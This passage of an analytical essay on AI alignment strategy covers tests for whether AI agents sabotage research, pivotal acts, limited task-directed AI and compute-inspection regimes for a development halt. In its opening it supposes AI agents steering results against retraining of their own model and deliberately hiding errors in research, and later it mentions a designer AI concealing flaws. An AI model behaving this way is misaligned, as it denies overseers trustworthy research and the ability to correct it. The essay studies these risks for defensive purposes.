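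The agents would also have to show that they weren't steering the results. Each project could have two versions that differ only in what happens if a proposed method works. In one version, the developer will use the method to retrain the agent's own model. In the other, the developer will use it to retrain an unrelated model. An honest researcher should reach the same conclusion in both. If agents reported success in 30 of 50 projects when the method would affect another model, but in only 15 of 50 when it would affect their own, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

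A capable schemer might recognise the experiment and behave well, so researchers would also need to know whether they could catch deliberate sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instructing an agent to hide errors in a body of research and having a second team use AI to look for them. If the agent planted 20 errors and the team had an independent 90% chance of finding each, the team would find all of them only about 12% of the time. A single missed error could make the next system unsafe if its safety depended on the flawed result.

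Developers could test non-agentic systems on forecasting experimental results, the part of alignment research that seems to suit them best. They could give a pure predictor and an outcome-trained agent the same descriptions of unpublished alignment experiments and compare their forecasts. If the predictor did equally well, a laboratory could let agents run the experiments and have the predictor, which has no goals that the results could affect, judge the evidence. If the predictor did much worse, the laboratory would have to rely on human judgement or on the same kind of agents whose honesty it was trying to establish.

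## Could a limited AI carry out a single act that prevents catastrophe?

Even if one laboratory used AI research to make its own systems safe, other laboratories might not have done the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that someone would have to use AI for a pivotal act, which would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic system. His standard example is releasing microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He uses this example only to show roughly how much power such an act would take, not as a proposal. In 2021 he told Richard Ngo that he had another act in mind, which would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable.

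### Why one safe system is not enough

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Suppose five groups each have a 30% chance per year of building a catastrophic AI. The chance that none of them builds one in three years is 0.7^15, or about 0.5%. If one group eliminates its own risk but doesn't reduce the others' risk, that chance rises only to about 1.4%. To raise it to 90%, each of the five groups would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.7%.

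People who use the term "pivotal act" keep its meaning narrow on purpose. A measure that raised humanity's chances of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to 51% would be well worth taking, but it would not be pivotal, because developers would go on building dangerous systems. Without this restriction, people could call almost any useful project pivotal by pointing to a long chain of indirect benefits.

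A critic in *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that the definition draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and steers people towards heroic deeds, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. In the example of the five groups, six measures that each halved every group's risk would lower that risk from 30% to about 0.5%. That is low enough, although none of the six would count as pivotal. The disagreement is about whether six such measures exist.

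### An AI that does one job and stops

Yudkowsky suggests that the act could be performed by a task-directed AI, which carries out people's orders and can finish each one with limited effort and resources. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, contrasts this with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority. The makers of a task-directed AI could give it only the abilities the job requires, and it could ask them questions as it worked. They would have to specify how to do one job safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, instead of specifying everything people value. According to Arbital, this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

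Part of the difficulty is getting an AI to stop once it has done enough. Suppose it has to paint a car pink, and one coat makes it 99% sure it has succeeded. An AI that maximises its chance of success will keep adding coats, cameras and guards to gain the last 1%. An AI that needs only to be 99% sure can stop after one coat, but it could also choose the plan with the guards, since that plan meets the threshold too. Researchers would therefore have to penalise side effects as well. Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that every part of the system should attempt only a bounded amount, and that the system should not model people's minds except in details its makers have approved.

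In the discussion under the *Task-directed AGI* page, Paul Christiano objected that an AI would soon become impractical if it had to consult people on every longer-term decision. He suggested having it predict their instructions instead. The reply was that an AI could probably learn to make a burrito with few side effects long before it could predict everything people would want. Christiano's objection matters less for a single act than for an AI in daily use, because people can deliberate over one job if they have the time.

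Whoever controls an obedient AI strong enough to carry out a pivotal act could also use it for their own ends, and they would be tempted to do so every time they gave it an order.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no safe system could do it

Yudkowsky's 2022 argument has three relevant steps. The first is that someone has to perform a pivotal act, because a safe but weak AI does nothing to stop the next developer. This step assumes only that some AI is dangerous and that the ability to build it will spread, so it doesn't depend on the necessity claim.

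Yudkowsky then argues that "There are no pivotal weak acts." If such an act required only abilities that people already have, they could perform it today. They can't, so it requires an AI that can work out things people can't, and he holds that no such AI is safe merely by being weak. But AlphaFold is far better than any person at predicting protein structures and has no way of taking control of anything. His conclusion follows only if a pivotal act needs a general search for ways to change the world, which is the claim that capable cognition must be consequentialist, applied to one task. His reason for thinking so is that an AI can't learn to melt the world's GPUs through a thousand failed attempts, so it would have to succeed at something very unlike its training. That is a good argument that the AI must generalise widely, though it might only have to generalise within chemistry.

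Finally, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check an AI's pivotal plan before using it, because the plan would depend on knowledge they lack. Thirteenth-century builders given an exact design for an air conditioner could study every part and still not understand why cold air came out. He infers that an AI whose plans people can fully understand must be weaker than they are in the relevant field.

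This argument doesn't hold in mathematics, where a program can check every line of a proof that no person could have found. The medieval builders could also have tested the machine in a shed. Such tests work for devices with local effects, but they can't show whether a single act that affects the whole world is safe.

The checking step also depends partly on whether the necessity claim is true. A consequentialist designer with the wrong goal would have a motive to hide flaws in its plan, and reviewers would have to outwit it. If the designer had no goals, reviewers would look for unintentional mistakes and for harm the plan could cause even if it succeeded.

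If an AI capable of the act must be consequentialist, the developer has to align a powerful consequentialist on one narrow task at the first attempt. Yudkowsky would count it as a success if the AI performed the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If the AI need not be consequentialist, a developer might be able to carry out the act by combining safer systems, such as a program that designs machines, a predictor that judges the designs, and a research assistant.

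### An engineering act

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could be superhuman at designing molecular machines without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He said a successor to AlphaFold could safely design such machines if the task were no different in kind from predicting how proteins fold, but he didn't believe it was.

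Ngo suggested comparing how much an AI's training score would gain from starting to model people with how much it would gain from getting better at engineering. If nearly all the gain came from engineering, training would put little pressure on the AI to learn about people. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had about the Apollo programme, that evolution selected people for chipping handaxes and scheming against one another, and that this was enough for them to build nuclear reactors.

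That history is good evidence that abilities can spread far beyond what training rewarded. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument, which requires engineering ability to grow into social skill. Evolution did reward outwitting other people, and human engineering grew out of social and practical skills.

Designing the machines would be only part of the act, however. The machines would have to find AI chips in homes, hospitals and military bunkers, and leave everything else alone. If the world had 20 million AI chips and the machines missed 0.1% of them, 20,000 would survive, enough for a large data centre. The chips' owners would also fight back. If the AI that designed the machines was safe because it knew nothing about people, it could not plan for any of this. People would have to do the planning themselves, and they would be releasing a self-copying machine that they had tested only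 in sealed rooms.

Someone proposed a less destructive act in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. An AI would develop a way to scan human brains and simulate them at high speed. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then watch the world's AI projects and intervene before one became dangerous. At 10,000 times normal speed, a copy would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

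Scanning and simulating human brains suits a limited AI better, since the work is mostly engineering and the copies would supply the understanding of people. The result is still hard to check, because a small error in the simulation might change a copy's judgement or values without showing when researchers interview it. Arbital lists specifying a faithful simulation as an unsolved problem.

### A proof that would save the world

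The safest candidate would be a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. He thought an AI might find the proof by combining a vast memory for shallow proof patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as people do.

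AI now seems to have much of the ability he was asking for. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of 2026 include many machine-checked proofs of new results. But nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop dangerous AI, and there are no aliens to trade with. Proving theorems therefore offers no known way to prevent catastrophe, whether or not hard tasks require consequentialism.

The nearest real equivalent is proving that software has no exploitable flaws. AI could write such proofs and an ordinary program could check them. In the discussion of Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked whether the proofs would also cover faults like Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about software relies on the hardware behaving as specified, and with Rowhammer it does not. Secure software could make it much harder for an AI to break into other people's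 computers, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous AI on its own computers.

Ngo suggested instead that AI could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs alarming enough to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky answered that this meant superhuman manipulation, about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI. His objection applies more to arguments than to demonstrations, because leaders can have their own experts repeat a demonstration. The attack on Hugging Face was a demonstration of sorts, and it contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training, although the agents weren't trying to persuade anyone. It did not bring about a worldwide halt, so a pivotal demonstration would need to have a far greater effect.

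### Who would carry it out?

Critch doubts that an AI company should plan such an act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepts that AI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project will probably do so eventually if the world lets it. He denies that the first company with a safe AI should therefore use it to shut down the others by force, whether by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them or making threats. He suggests that the company could instead show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they could then help regulate everyone.

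He argues that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other institutions won't cooperate with people who plan to sabotage them. Inside the company, a new employee who disagrees looks like a possible traitor. If the team gets the power it wants, it will feel pressure to use that power before a rival can respond. Departing staff will spread word of the plan, and rivals who fear for their property and even their safety will take more risks to gain that power first.

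In the example with five groups, suppose fear of the plan raised the yearly risk posed by each of the other four groups from 30% to 40%. The chance that the world survived the year until the plan could be carried out would fall by nearly half, from 24% to 13%.

Critch prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions together bring about the decisive change. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet more secure and includes devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable hardware that appears to be running rogue AI. Different companies and governments would design the devices, build them and install them in their own territories. He doesn't object to humanity having such devices for emergencies, only to AI companies being the ones who plan to have them.

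Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be open about the fact that anything powerful enough to prevent catastrophe would be frightening.

Another participant in the discussion distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. American regulators held back COVID-19 tests in early 2020, which avoided harm from bad tests but allowed far more harm from the lack of testing. Similarly, extra committees might make the most careful AI project safer while a careless one overtook it. This participant compared a pivotal act to a very specific key for a very specific lock, and thought even a 10% chance of needing one was reason not to make the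 subject taboo. A critic estimated a 2% to 5% chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution.

Critch's case against secret plans by one company is convincing whether or not capable cognition must be consequentialist, because it concerns how people react to a threat. His alternative also requires less of AI, since people would do the negotiating and installing. But if a process needed 12 governments and each had an independent 90% chance of doing its part, there would be only a 28% chance that all 12 did. A workable process therefore has to succeed even if some governments refuse, which again raises Yudkowsky's question about force.

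### From a single act to an agreed halt

When Ngo suggested in 2021 that AI might help to monitor all the world's AI projects, Yudkowsky answered that governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work. He added that the AI would do little of the work, and asked why people couldn't start monitoring now. MIRI has since moved towards the option he dismissed. In 2024 it announced that its priority was to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI by international agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares argued for such a halt in their 2025 book. They could change course without becoming optimistic about politics, because solving alignment in time looked even less likely.

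The leading companies never adopted pivotal acts as a public strategy, as Critch noted with relief in 2022. According to *Bounded AI might be viable*, they also have little interest in systems that are safe because they are limited. The post is an attempt to change this by showing that such systems could be nearly as profitable in the short term.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Evaluators can tell outsiders what a company is building but don't stop the work, so these commitments fall far short of the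 halt MIRI wants.

The case for a halt needs only the premises that developers may soon build an AI that could kill everyone and that they don't know how to make it safe. It doesn't depend on the necessity claim, which matters more for deciding what a halt should cover. If every AI able to do the hardest tasks must be a consequentialist, a limit on the computing power used in training would rule out little that people could have used safely. If the claim is false, the same limit would also rule out powerful predictors and designers that might have been safe. An agreement could exempt them, but inspectors would then have to tell them apart from agents, which is as hard as it is for tool AI. Someone who rejects the claim might still prefer a limit without exemptions because it is easier to enforce.

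A halt also works only for a limited time if research continues. If better methods halved the computing needed for a dangerous AI every year, a system that needs 1,000 times the legal limit today would fit within it after ten years. Governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly, restrict the research as well, or use the time to make AI safe.

Limited AI could do some of the inspecting. If one declared chip in 1,000 were running forbidden training, inspectors who checked 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. They would need software that recognises forbidden training from a chip's records, power use or network traffic. To find undeclared data centres, they would need other software that searches satellite images, electricity use and trade records. AI could also help prove that the inspection software reports only what the agreement allows, which might reassure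 countries worried about spying.

These are classification and proof tasks, which non-agentic systems already do well. Engineers would have to keep retraining the classifiers as cheaters adapted, but none of the tasks seems to need an AI that pursues outcomes in the world. People would handle the hardest parts, which are getting countries to sign and deciding what to do about one that cheats.

### What the plan would have to specify

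Anyone who still relies on a pivotal act has to say what the act is. Yudkowsky has not disclosed his preferred act, so outsiders can't estimate what it would require. A trusted panel could assess a secret proposal by dividing it into steps, assigning people every step they can do, and treating the rest as the AI's critical task. If people could do every step, they could begin without waiting for better AI.

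The next question is how capable an AI has to be for the remaining steps, and whether it would be dangerous at that level. Ngo's comparison suggests an experiment. Researchers could train one design system only on chemistry and engineering, and another, with the same amount of computing, on those subjects plus a large amount of ordinary human writing. They could give both the same molecular device design problems and test how well each predicts what people would do. If the narrow system designed devices equally well but could barely predict people's behavior, the engineering route would look more promising. If its designs were much worse, or it could predict people's behavior fairly well anyway, that would support Yudkowsky's "not by default".

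Reviewers would also need a way to check the AI's output. Researchers could measure how well reviewers do this by planting flaws in some of the designs, as in the tests suggested for oracles and alignment research. But no laboratory test would catch a harm that appeared only after millions of devices had spread. An act that people could start in one building, watch for a month and switch off would therefore be a much better candidate than one that was over in a day.
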